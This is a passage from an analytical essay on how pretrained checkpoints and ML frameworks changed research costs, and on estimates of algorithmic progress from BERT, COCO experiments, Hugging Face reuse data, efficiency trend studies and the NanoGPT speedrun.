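|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 TPUs × 96 hours = 384 TPU-hours | 16 TPUs × 96 hours = 1,536 TPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning for one task | At most 1 TPU-hour | At most 1 TPU-hour |
| Ratio | At least 384 to 1 | At least 1,536 to 1 |

Fine-tuning on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, took about half an hour, so the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning hours for BERT-Large was about 3,000 to 1. In practice, users fine-tune more than once. Devlin and colleagues tried four step sizes per task, and four one-hour runs would lower the ratio to 384 to 1. The pretraining hours are also too low because they leave out the trial runs Google needed to develop the recipe.

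The field's saving depends on how many people share a checkpoint. If 100 groups each pretrained BERT-Large and adapted it to one task, they would use 100 × 1,537 = 153,700 TPU-hours. If one group pretrains it and all 100 adapt it, they use 1,536 + 100 = 1,636, or about 94 times less. But few of those groups would have pretrained BERT-Large themselves. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) expected that most researchers using BERT would never need to pretrain their own model. Without the checkpoint, most would have trained a smaller model and got worse results.

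Pretraining also became cheaper. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) put the hardware cost of a large, fast training cluster at $4.8 million to $12.8 million, and described training BERT in 12 days on academic equipment worth about $600,000. *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021) gave a recipe that took 24 hours on a single low-end server and produced a model that came close to BERT-Base on standard language tests. In 2021, reusing a pretrained model of that quality therefore saved a researcher a day of machine time, plus the work of getting the recipe running.

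### Can training from scratch catch up?

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested what a checkpoint adds to the final result, which the cost ratio doesn't show. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, they trained the same network from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The task was to find and box objects in photographs from COCO, which has about 118,000 labeled training images. The score is average precision, where higher is better.

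| Training steps on COCO | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

A researcher who stopped at 180,000 steps, a normal schedule at the time, would have concluded that pretraining added 3.5 points. With three times as many steps, the advantage disappeared. Kaiming He and colleagues changed only the length of training and the way the network rescales its internal values. They kept the other settings from an earlier system of theirs, which suited pretrained networks, so the comparison if anything favored pretraining.

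On this task the checkpoint mostly saved time. Suppose a run takes one day from pretrained weights and three days from scratch, and the researcher needs half a day between runs. The checkpoint then allows 20 runs in a 30-day month instead of 8.6, so research throughput rises 2.3-fold.

ImageNet pretraining saved almost no computation in total, however. It processes 1.28 million small images 100 times, or about 6.4 trillion pixels at the image sizes that He and colleagues give. A normal fine-tuning schedule on COCO adds 3.0 trillion, bringing the total to 9.4 trillion. Training from scratch on COCO for three times as long as that schedule takes 9.1 trillion. Researchers who download a checkpoint wait less because someone else has already processed two-thirds of the pixels.

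The result changed when labeled images were scarce:

| COCO training images | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 images, extra training did not help, and tuning the settings for the network trained from scratch raised its score only to 5.4. A pretrained network with 1,000 images did slightly better than a network trained from scratch with 3,500. COCO images contain about seven labeled objects each, so using the checkpoint instead of labeling 2,500 more images saved roughly 17,500 hand-labeled objects.

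Training from scratch also did worse on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining. VOC has about 15,000 training images but only 2.3 labeled objects per image, or roughly 35,000 in total. That is between the 24,500 objects in 3,500 COCO images, where training from scratch failed, and the 70,000 in 10,000 images, where it worked. The number of labeled objects may therefore matter more than the number of images, as He and colleagues suspected.

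*Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (2019) found much the same when training networks to locate body parts in images. Networks trained from scratch on half the data caught up with pretrained ones after six times as much training, but those trained on 160 images never did. Networks trained from scratch also did worse on images unlike those in the training set, however long they trained, so a network that catches up on the standard test may still be less reliable on other kinds of images.

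### Language tasks with few labels

Devlin and Chang wrote that a typical language task had only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labeled examples. RTE, one of the smallest datasets in the BERT tests, has 2,500 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. BERT-Large got 70.1% right, compared with 61.7% for the best system that predated pretrained Transformers.

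Pretraining alone did not guarantee a gain. OpenAI's GPT, a pretrained Transformer about the size of BERT-Base, scored only 56.0% on RTE. BERT-Large improved results by 1.7 points on a collection with 67,000 labeled examples and by 6.1 points on one with 392,000, so its gains did not shrink steadily as the number of labels increased.

These comparisons are weaker than the COCO experiment because the older systems used different and usually smaller networks. Devlin and colleagues did not report training BERT's own network from scratch on each task. Small datasets also give noisy scores. Google Research warned that repeating the same fine-tuning command on MRPC, a set of 3,600 sentence pairs, could give an accuracy between 84% and 88%. But training a network with 340 million weights from scratch on 2,500 sentence pairs would almost certainly have failed, as training from scratch did on 1,000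 photographs. In language, checkpoints let people work on tasks for which they could not have collected enough labels.

### How people reuse models

Hugging Face's hub held 2,669,509 public models on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Few people other than their makers use most of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the hub's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, so they had access to more precise records than the public counts. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads. Over the whole period, 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the total, ranked among the 200 most popular in at least one week, and they accounted for half of all downloads.

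Downloads are a rough measure of use. The program vLLM, for instance, downloads an old, small model whenever its automatic tests run. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only one download per user per day, and many of their analyses included only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The typical download is still about the size of BERT-Large, while a few users run very large models.

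People also build new models from old ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees across 1.86 million models. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantized copies are useful, but they repackage an existing model. In the year to August 2025, three groups that specialize in repackaging accounted for over 22% of the downloads of new models.

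*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found 409 earlier models, data sets and other components behind Olmo 3 Instruct, an open language model, linked to it through chains of up to eight steps. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only what developers documented. Laufer and colleagues found that the description of a derived model was on average about half as long as its parent's.

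### Which models scientists use

Checkpoints also spread outside machine learning. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined 522,248 papers that cite any of 1,629 foundation models. They used a language model to classify, from the text around each citation, whether the researchers had used, customized or only mentioned the foundation model. Counting citations alone would have overstated adoption by 160%. After correcting for classification errors, they estimated that the share of all scientific papers that used or customized a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. The share was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science.

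Scientists mostly use old, small models. The models' average age when the papers using them were published ranged from 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry to 6.0 in physics. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models developers built had more. The average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. In 2015, adopted models were 5.4 times larger than new ones.

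Trišović and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists are missing out on recent advances. Papers that used a model with ten times more parameters received 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. But well-funded groups can run larger models and may get more citations anyway. Some of the lag is the time it takes to finish and publish a paper. A biologist who wants to count cells in an image may also not need a model with 100 billion parameters, and vision models made up 62% of all use. Still, the lag seems real. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the company's own figures, reported that no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, although older models also get more automatic downloads.

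Most of this reuse depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They made up 78% of the models scientists adopted from 2019 on. The share is lower for recent language models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research itself, not counting help with writing. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. The share using open-weight models reached 44.0%, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for half of that share.

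After adjusting for date and subfield, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions in 2026 used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use open-weight models from elsewhere. Dunivin couldn't separate the effects of price, performance, language and access. Researchers seem to choose from the good models available to them rather than simply favoring openness on principle, so the companies that release those models have a large influence on which ones researchers use.

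### A whole project saved

Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 30 days with a pretrained checkpoint, and that without one, gathering the text, debugging the code and running the pretraining would take another 60. The checkpoint cuts the project from 90 days to 30, making it three times as fast. If 30 of the original 90 days went into coding, even instant coding would make the project only 1.5 times as fast. In a case like this, frameworks probably saved much less time than a checkpoint.

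The comparison overstates the time checkpoints saved, because most groups would have planned a smaller project instead of spending the 60 days. But it also leaves out projects that nobody could have done without checkpoints, such as the language tasks with too few labels. Those projects may have been the larger benefit for academic groups, which had little compute of their own.

### How released models steer research

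A checkpoint's weights fit only the network design they came from. A researcher who compares four ways of fine-tuning BERT-Base needs at most four TPU-hours. Testing four new network designs at the same scale needs 4 × 384 = 1,536 TPU-hours, because each has to be pretrained from the start. Fine-tuning experiments on a released checkpoint therefore take hundreds of times less compute than experiments with new designs, which is a strong reason to keep the released design and vary other things.

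Some of that shift was a clear gain. Devlin and colleagues observed that BERT reduced the need for specially engineered networks for each language task, and much of the work on those networks had become redundant. In object detection, the shift also had a drawback. Researchers had trained detectors from scratch in the 1990s, but after ImageNet checkpoints became standard, they came to believe that this was very difficult, and some designed special networks to make it possible. Kaiming He and colleagues then did it with standard networks and longer training. The checkpoints were so convenient that for several years few researchers tested whether detectors needed them.

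Laufer and colleagues found that base models often support many languages, while the models people make from them usually list fewer, most often English.

### Reuse and algorithmic progress

Downloading a checkpoint doesn't count as algorithmic progress, because somebody still had to do the computation behind it. Fine-tuning BERT-Large takes one TPU-hour, but the result takes 1,537 in total, including the 1,536 that Google used for pretraining. Counting only the last hour would make this look like a 1,537-fold gain in efficiency. Similarly, the pixel counts from COCO show that training from scratch and fine-tuning a pretrained model used nearly equal amounts of computation once pretraining is included.

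Reuse can still lead to progress indirectly, because cheaper runs allow more experiments. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face, reports 151,448 models on the hub derived from Qwen. But these include many quantized copies and minor adaptations, so the count is weak evidence of how many contain a better method.

The cheaper BERT recipe of 2021, a clear case of algorithmic progress, cut the cost of training a BERT-like model through software optimizations, design choices and careful tuning. Its developers could aim for BERT's published scores, but they could not start from BERT's weights, because testing a pretraining recipe meant pretraining a model from scratch each time.

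## Trend lines: did algorithmic progress change pace after major tool releases?

The more efficient BERT recipe was one of many improvements that cut the computation needed for a given result. Several groups have estimated how fast such improvements added up after AlexNet in 2012. If frameworks helped researchers find better methods sooner, progress should have sped up as the frameworks spread.

### Counting operations on retrained models

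The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and count the arithmetic operations that successive models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They retrained later image classifiers, mostly using PyTorch's example code and suggested settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. At that rate, the required computation halves about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

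Small training choices change the measured efficiency gain. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the step size smoothly instead of in sudden drops, the measured efficiency of newer networks often rose two- to fourfold. Training AlexNet for 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have given almost the same accuracy, and the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

The target accuracy can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the computation needed to reach 60% classification accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Old networks needed enormous computation to reach a high target, so choosing one makes the newer methods look far better.

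### Fitting a formula to published models

To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published ImageNet results. In simplified form, its central part is:

log(effective compute) = constant + *A* × (year − 2012) + *B* × log(training compute)

*A* measures how much a later publication date helps, and *B* measures how much more computation helps. Their ratio converts a year of better methods into an equivalent amount of computation. With the estimates *A* = 0.159 and *B* = 0.154, a year of better methods is worth about 2.8 times as much computation, or a doubling every eight months. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave an average doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

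Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the method to text. They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had all the necessary data, and tried about 90 versions of the formula, judging each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months.

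| Study | Task and period | Doubling time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 16 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification, from 2012 | 8.95 (3.55 to 25.40) | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language modeling, 2012–2023 | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |

People who need an overall rate of algorithmic progress still rely on these studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a single 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including the last two in the table, into a range that starts at 1.9-fold a year.

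### How uncertain the estimates are

In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found that the error bars on published estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess for recent progress was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This does not show that progress sped up from the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, because the newer guess also counts gains from training done after a model has learned to predict text, which Ho and colleagues left out.

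One problem is that few models have a known release date, known training compute and a score on a test that stayed in use for years, so a single pair can produce an absurd trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

The formulas also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, a problem that more data would not fix. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the result. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 point for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and one laboratory uses ten times as much computation as another. If its methods are also twice as efficient, its model will score 1.3 points higher.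 An analyst who sees only computation and scores will attribute all 1.3 points to the extra computation.

The next year, both laboratories use ten times more computation and improve their methods 2.5-fold, so each score rises by 1.4 points. The analyst attributes 1.3 of those points to computation and 0.1 to methods, and so estimates that methods improved only 1.2-fold. If the bigger spender had started with methods half as efficient as its rival's, the analyst would have estimated a tenfold improvement. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review and led the language study, accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate, and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

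### Testing for a trend break

To test whether TensorFlow's release changed the pace, a researcher would fit a line that can bend at the release date, *T*:

log(efficiency) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time in years and *b* is the pace before the release. The last term is zero until *T* and then grows, so *c* is the change in pace. If *c* is clearly above zero, progress sped up.

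The vision estimate shows how hard it is to detect a change of pace. A doubling time of 8.95 months means efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the slope *b* is 0.93 in natural logarithms. If TensorFlow made progress 30% faster, *b* would rise by 0.28 to 1.21, or about 3.35-fold a year. Both paces are well inside the estimate's interval of 1.4-fold to 10-fold a year. After four years, the faster pace would have made models about three times more efficient than the old trend predicted, but changing how the step size fell during training moved some of Hernandez and Brown's measurements by about as much.

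Suppose we had 32 models spread evenly from four years before the release to four years after, with a typical error of a factor of three in each model's measured efficiency. The estimate of *c* would then have a standard error of 0.34, which is larger than the change we are looking for. The pace would have to double, to more than sixfold a year, for us to have an 80% chance of detecting a break at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a 30% change would take about eleven times as many models.

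A change of pace is harder to detect in real data, because nobody observes a model's efficiency directly. Researchers have to estimate it along with the effect of computation, which grew over the same years. The early years also have the fewest models. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore assumed a constant pace, but warned readers not to conclude that it really had been constant.

Ho and colleagues ran a simple version of the test, letting the pace of progress differ before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but only the 2017 speedup stood out. The speedup at the 2016 cutoff, less than two months after TensorFlow's release, was slight. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but concluded that the test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

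The 2017 result is hard to attribute to a tool. PyTorch launched early that year, but the Transformer also appeared in 2017, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a test allows only for a change of pace, a single jump can look like faster progress. Ho and colleagues also had little data from before 2017, so the earlier pace is uncertain.

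Gradual adoption makes a break in the trend even harder to find. Suppose that a fifth of researchers adopt a tool each year and that progress is 30% faster once everyone has it. After four years, models would be about 1.6 times as efficient as they would have been without the tool, compared with three times if everyone had adopted it at once. TensorFlow also had predecessors such as Theano, so a break in late 2015 would at most reflect its advantage over them.

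CUDA and Theano might have mattered most, but the three studies cannot test their effect because both tools appeared before 2012, when the data begin. Hernandez and Brown thought that AlexNet itself was a large gain in efficiency, but they did not try to measure it, because that would require working out how much computation older methods needed to match it. Even a perfectly steady trend from 2005 would not show that tools had no effect, since they may have kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

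### What the gains consist of

A trend line represents progress as a steady flow of small improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked for the individual improvements behind that progress. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain by 2023, and the paper tried to reproduce that gain by experiment.

They first took a small Transformer and changed one part at a time, such as the optimizer, the activation function or the way it encodes word positions. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, came to 21.7-fold, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

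Gundlach's team also ran the experiment that Epoch AI cites, in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. They plotted performance against computation for each network, extended both curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the Transformer.

The other large gain came from how developers divided computation between a bigger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can increase one only by reducing the other. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that both should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly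 to experiments that were too small.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold | 72% |
| Equal growth of model and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two sources account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The other sources, which include the kind of change that frameworks made quick to try, together added less than tenfold. The reconstructed total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small improvements they did not test could explain the gap.

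If they are right, a trend line can be steady without a steady supply of ideas. Suppose developers switch to the Transformer once, add one fixed twofold improvement, and then only use more computation each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developers' models would become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A trend break could therefore appear because companies began spending more on training, even if researchers were working no faster.

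Two large events are also too few to test for a change in slope. To tell whether tools sped up progress, we would need to know whether they brought the Transformer and the scaling correction forward, and by how long. Faster coding probably mattered little for the correction. Finding it took a series of very expensive training runs, so cheaper computation would have helped more.

The main weakness of this account is the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion applies to. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two curves' slopes by 25% in either direction and found that the first two sources still accounted for most of the total. They also acknowledge that more tuning might make LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the Transformer's share. This is a real possibility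 because people have spent years tuning large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and the re-tests of published methods showed how much a badly tuned rival can affect a comparison.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also says that the Transformer depends on scale, but it attributes a large portion of the gains to improvements that work at any scale. One example is FlashAttention, a faster way to run a Transformer's attention step, in which the network compares each word with others. FlashAttention saves time but not operations, so Gundlach's measure doesn't count this gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues, like Gundlach, that improvements that depend on scale probably account for most of the gains.

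### Byrnes's reading and the objections to it

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, built on Gundlach's results to argue that people greatly overstate the exponential trend. He thinks the Transformer with well-chosen settings was a major advance, but that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably added up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models and asked for corrections.

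He puts faster code in a separate category, which he calls optimizations. It covers most of what GPU libraries and framework updates do, such as spreading work over many chips or storing numbers with fewer digits. These gains have a ceiling, because a program cannot use more than 100% of a chip. Engineers also have to repeat much of the work for each new generation of hardware. A company may need a lot of clever engineering to keep its chips equally busy while it buys thousands more, but its efficiency figures will not improve.

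As a check, Byrnes broke down a well-known cost reduction. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less. That is a 2.5-fold fall every year for seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better training text) = 600

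On that guess, faster code accounts for only 14% of the gain in logarithmic terms. But he chose the factors to fit the total, and several other combinations would fit equally well.

The comments on the post include some strong objections. One reader listed over a dozen newer techniques from the models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimizer Muon, and estimated that the field had more than 40 such techniques in total. Gundlach replied that these came after 2023, when the period his paper covers ends. That answers the objection to his paper, but not to Byrnes's estimate, which runs to 2026. Byrnes first estimated a 3- to 5-fold gain beyond the Transformer and its scaling correction, then raised it to 10-fold after reading the comments.

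The same reader thought an earlier version of the post gave faster code too much credit. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, and several runs from 2022 to 2025 used between 38% and 55%. That is less than a twofold improvement, which supports Byrnes's point that this engineering mostly keeps up with larger machines.

Another reader defended Ho and colleagues' method. Their data include models from different years with similar amounts of computation, so if later models were no better, the estimated progress should be zero. This would be true with plenty of clean data, but later models also tended to use more computation. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fit nearly as well as the one they preferred. The data therefore can't show whether methods kept improving at every scale or a few methods helped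 more as models grew.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Models published years apart differ in dozens of ways at once, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, makes individual changes visible. Contestants race to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed test loss on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each new record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

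METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Some records came directly from new tools. Record 7 was an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, which made training 9% faster, according to Byrnes. Record 12 adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for writing efficient attention patterns, and gained 30%.

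FlexAttention gave a 30% speedup over the previous record. If we treat that as a factor of 1.3, it accounts for about 8% of the 31-fold gain in logarithmic terms, and the PyTorch upgrade accounts for another 2 or 3%. Without these two changes, the gain would have been about 22-fold. That is a substantial contribution from changes that METR describes as mostly a matter of adopting existing software.

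Other records also relied on existing work. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

The inventions include Muon, which developers of much larger models later adopted, so the 1.6-fold speedup understates their value outside the contest. METR classified the records with help from an AI model, and reasonable people could sort some of them differently. The list also leaves out ideas that failed.

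The speedrun shows that a trend-break test can mislead even when the data are detailed. A reader of Byrnes's post tested every possible break point and found a break at record 12, when FlexAttention arrived. But the reader also found that records brought smaller gains after that point. FlexAttention probably did not cause the slowdown, since it arrived around the time contestants had used up many of the easy improvements.

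The reader's test counted records instead of months, and progress in the NanoGPT speedrun looks different when measured in months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. A tool released in the summer of 2025 would therefore appear to have restarted progress, even if it had no effect.

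Tools can also slow progress without anyone noticing. One setting in the speedrun code had no effect for months because the compiled program did not use it, and the contestants missed this until an AI agent found it.

The 9% and 30% are savings in machine time. The speedrun doesn't measure how many hours PyTorch saved the 36 contributors, which should matter most for how fast they found new ideas. They also had to work with a small model and a few minutes of training, so some of their tricks won't help larger models.

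### Fewer operations or faster ones?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count operations, so they leave out gains from software that performs the same operations faster. Two researchers who tried to measure these gains got very different answers. According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach both compared the speedrun's results with the original 2019 GPT-2 training and found that the number of operations fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. But Whitfill estimated a total speedup of 707-fold, while Gundlach estimated a cost reduction of about 75-fold. Dividing these totals by the reduction in operations leaves a gain from faster execution of roughly 20-fold for Whitfill and a little over 2-fold for Gundlach.

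Most of the difference probably comes from what each study held fixed. Whitfill compared running times on the same hardware, so his total includes gains from FlashAttention and from bf16, a 16-bit number format that modern chips process much faster than 32-bit formats. Gundlach compared costs and separated out the fall in the price of computing.

Suppose a 2019 program used 40% of the peak speed of a 2019 chip, but uses only 5% of a new chip's because it ignores the new chip's special features. A modern program uses 50% of the new chip's peak speed. If we run both programs on the new chip, software made training ten times faster. If we run each program on the chip of its own time, software improved only 1.25-fold, from 40% to 50%, and the rest of the gain counts as better hardware. Both calculations are correct, but the second is safer to combine with estimates of growing computation, because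 the first would count the new chip's features twice, once as hardware and once as software.

Gundlach also found that faster execution accounted for only about a 1.1-fold gain in the speedrun, because the contest began from code that engineers had already optimized. GPU libraries probably brought larger gains when researchers were replacing slow, handwritten code. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold saving. Better methods had reduced the number of operations needed for the same accuracy only tenfold. The rest of the saving came from faster chips, lower cloud prices and keeping the GPUs busier, but the contest results don't show how much each contributed.

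The algorithmic trend may also include some gains from tools. When a paper did not give enough detail to count operations, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated them from training time, often assuming that GPUs ran at 30% of their peak speed. If a new version of cuDNN raised the actual speed from 30% to 60% of peak, the same training run would take half as long, and the estimated number of operations would also halve. The faster software would then look like a better training method.

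## Growth accounting: more researchers or faster researchers?

The trend lines show no change of pace that clearly matches the arrival of a tool, so the tools may have done little for progress. But the number of machine learning researchers also grew many times over without a clear speedup. Growth accounting, which economists use to split growth into its causes, helps explain how more people and better tools can both matter while progress stays steady.

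### The idea production function

An idea production function links research effort to progress. With tools as a separate symbol, a common version is:

growth rate of *A* = θ × (*m* × *L*)<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

- *A* is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *m* is the tool multiplier. It is 1 without new tools and 2 if tools let each researcher do twice as much. Effective research effort is *m* × *L*.
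- λ (lambda) is the power that determines how well effort adds up. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If it is below 1, people partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, they don't get harder. If it is 1, the same effort achieves half the pace each time *A* doubles.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

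*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995, and uses one symbol for all research effort instead of *m* × *L*.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and its methods become 2.5 times more efficient every year. Some years later it has 2,500 researchers, a new tool has doubled what each of them can do, and its methods still improve at the same rate. Effective research effort has risen fivefold (2.5 × 2), so if λ is 1, ideas must have become five times harder to find.

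The tool still mattered a great deal. Without it, effective effort would halve, and so would the growth rate on a log scale, from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year. Someone who counted only researchers would conclude that ideas had become 2.5 times harder to find, not five times. The trend wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would look the same if the tool had done nothing and ideas had become only 2.5 times harder to find. A steady trend is therefore compatible with very helpful tools but isn't evidence for them.

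### Why a tool may not change the long-run pace

Under this equation, even a large one-time gain from a tool speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose that efficiency doubles every nine months, λ and β are both 1, and the number of researchers grows just fast enough to keep that pace. Then a tool doubles everyone's effective effort overnight:

| Time since the tool arrived | Pace compared with before | Efficiency compared with no tool |
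|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 9 months | 1.33 times | 1.50 times |
| 18 months | 1.14 times | 1.75 times |
| 36 months | 1.03 times | 1.94 times |

At first, progress is twice as fast. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and after three years the pace is almost back to normal. Methods stay nearly twice as efficient as they would have been.

A trend-break test could therefore miss this gain even with perfect data. The pace would stay higher only if the tool multiplier kept growing. A series of tools such as CUDA, Theano and PyTorch might have kept it growing, but then no single release date would stand out.

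### How many researchers there were

Conference records show how quickly the field grew before AI assistants became common. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists the papers published each year at ICLR and at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference:

| Year | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 69 | 412 |
| 2016 | 80 | 572 |
| 2018 | 336 | 1,013 |
| 2020 | 685 | 1,903 |
| 2022 | 1,094 | 2,674 |

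The combined total rose 7.8-fold in eight years, or about 29% a year. Across five leading conferences, including these two, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold rise. This slightly overstates the growth because one of the five did not meet in 2014.

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts authors as well as papers, and its growth rates imply that the number of authors posting AI papers on arXiv rose about 34% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, or 46-fold in total. Part of this growth came from many established researchers starting to post preprints. From 2010 to 2023, computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while formal publications in the field only doubled.

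Student numbers are harder to find. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, about 4,000 people a year earn doctorates in computer science or electrical engineering in the United States. An average of about 43,000 people a year posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024, so most of them must have trained in other countries or other fields, or published without a doctorate.

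### Falling research productivity

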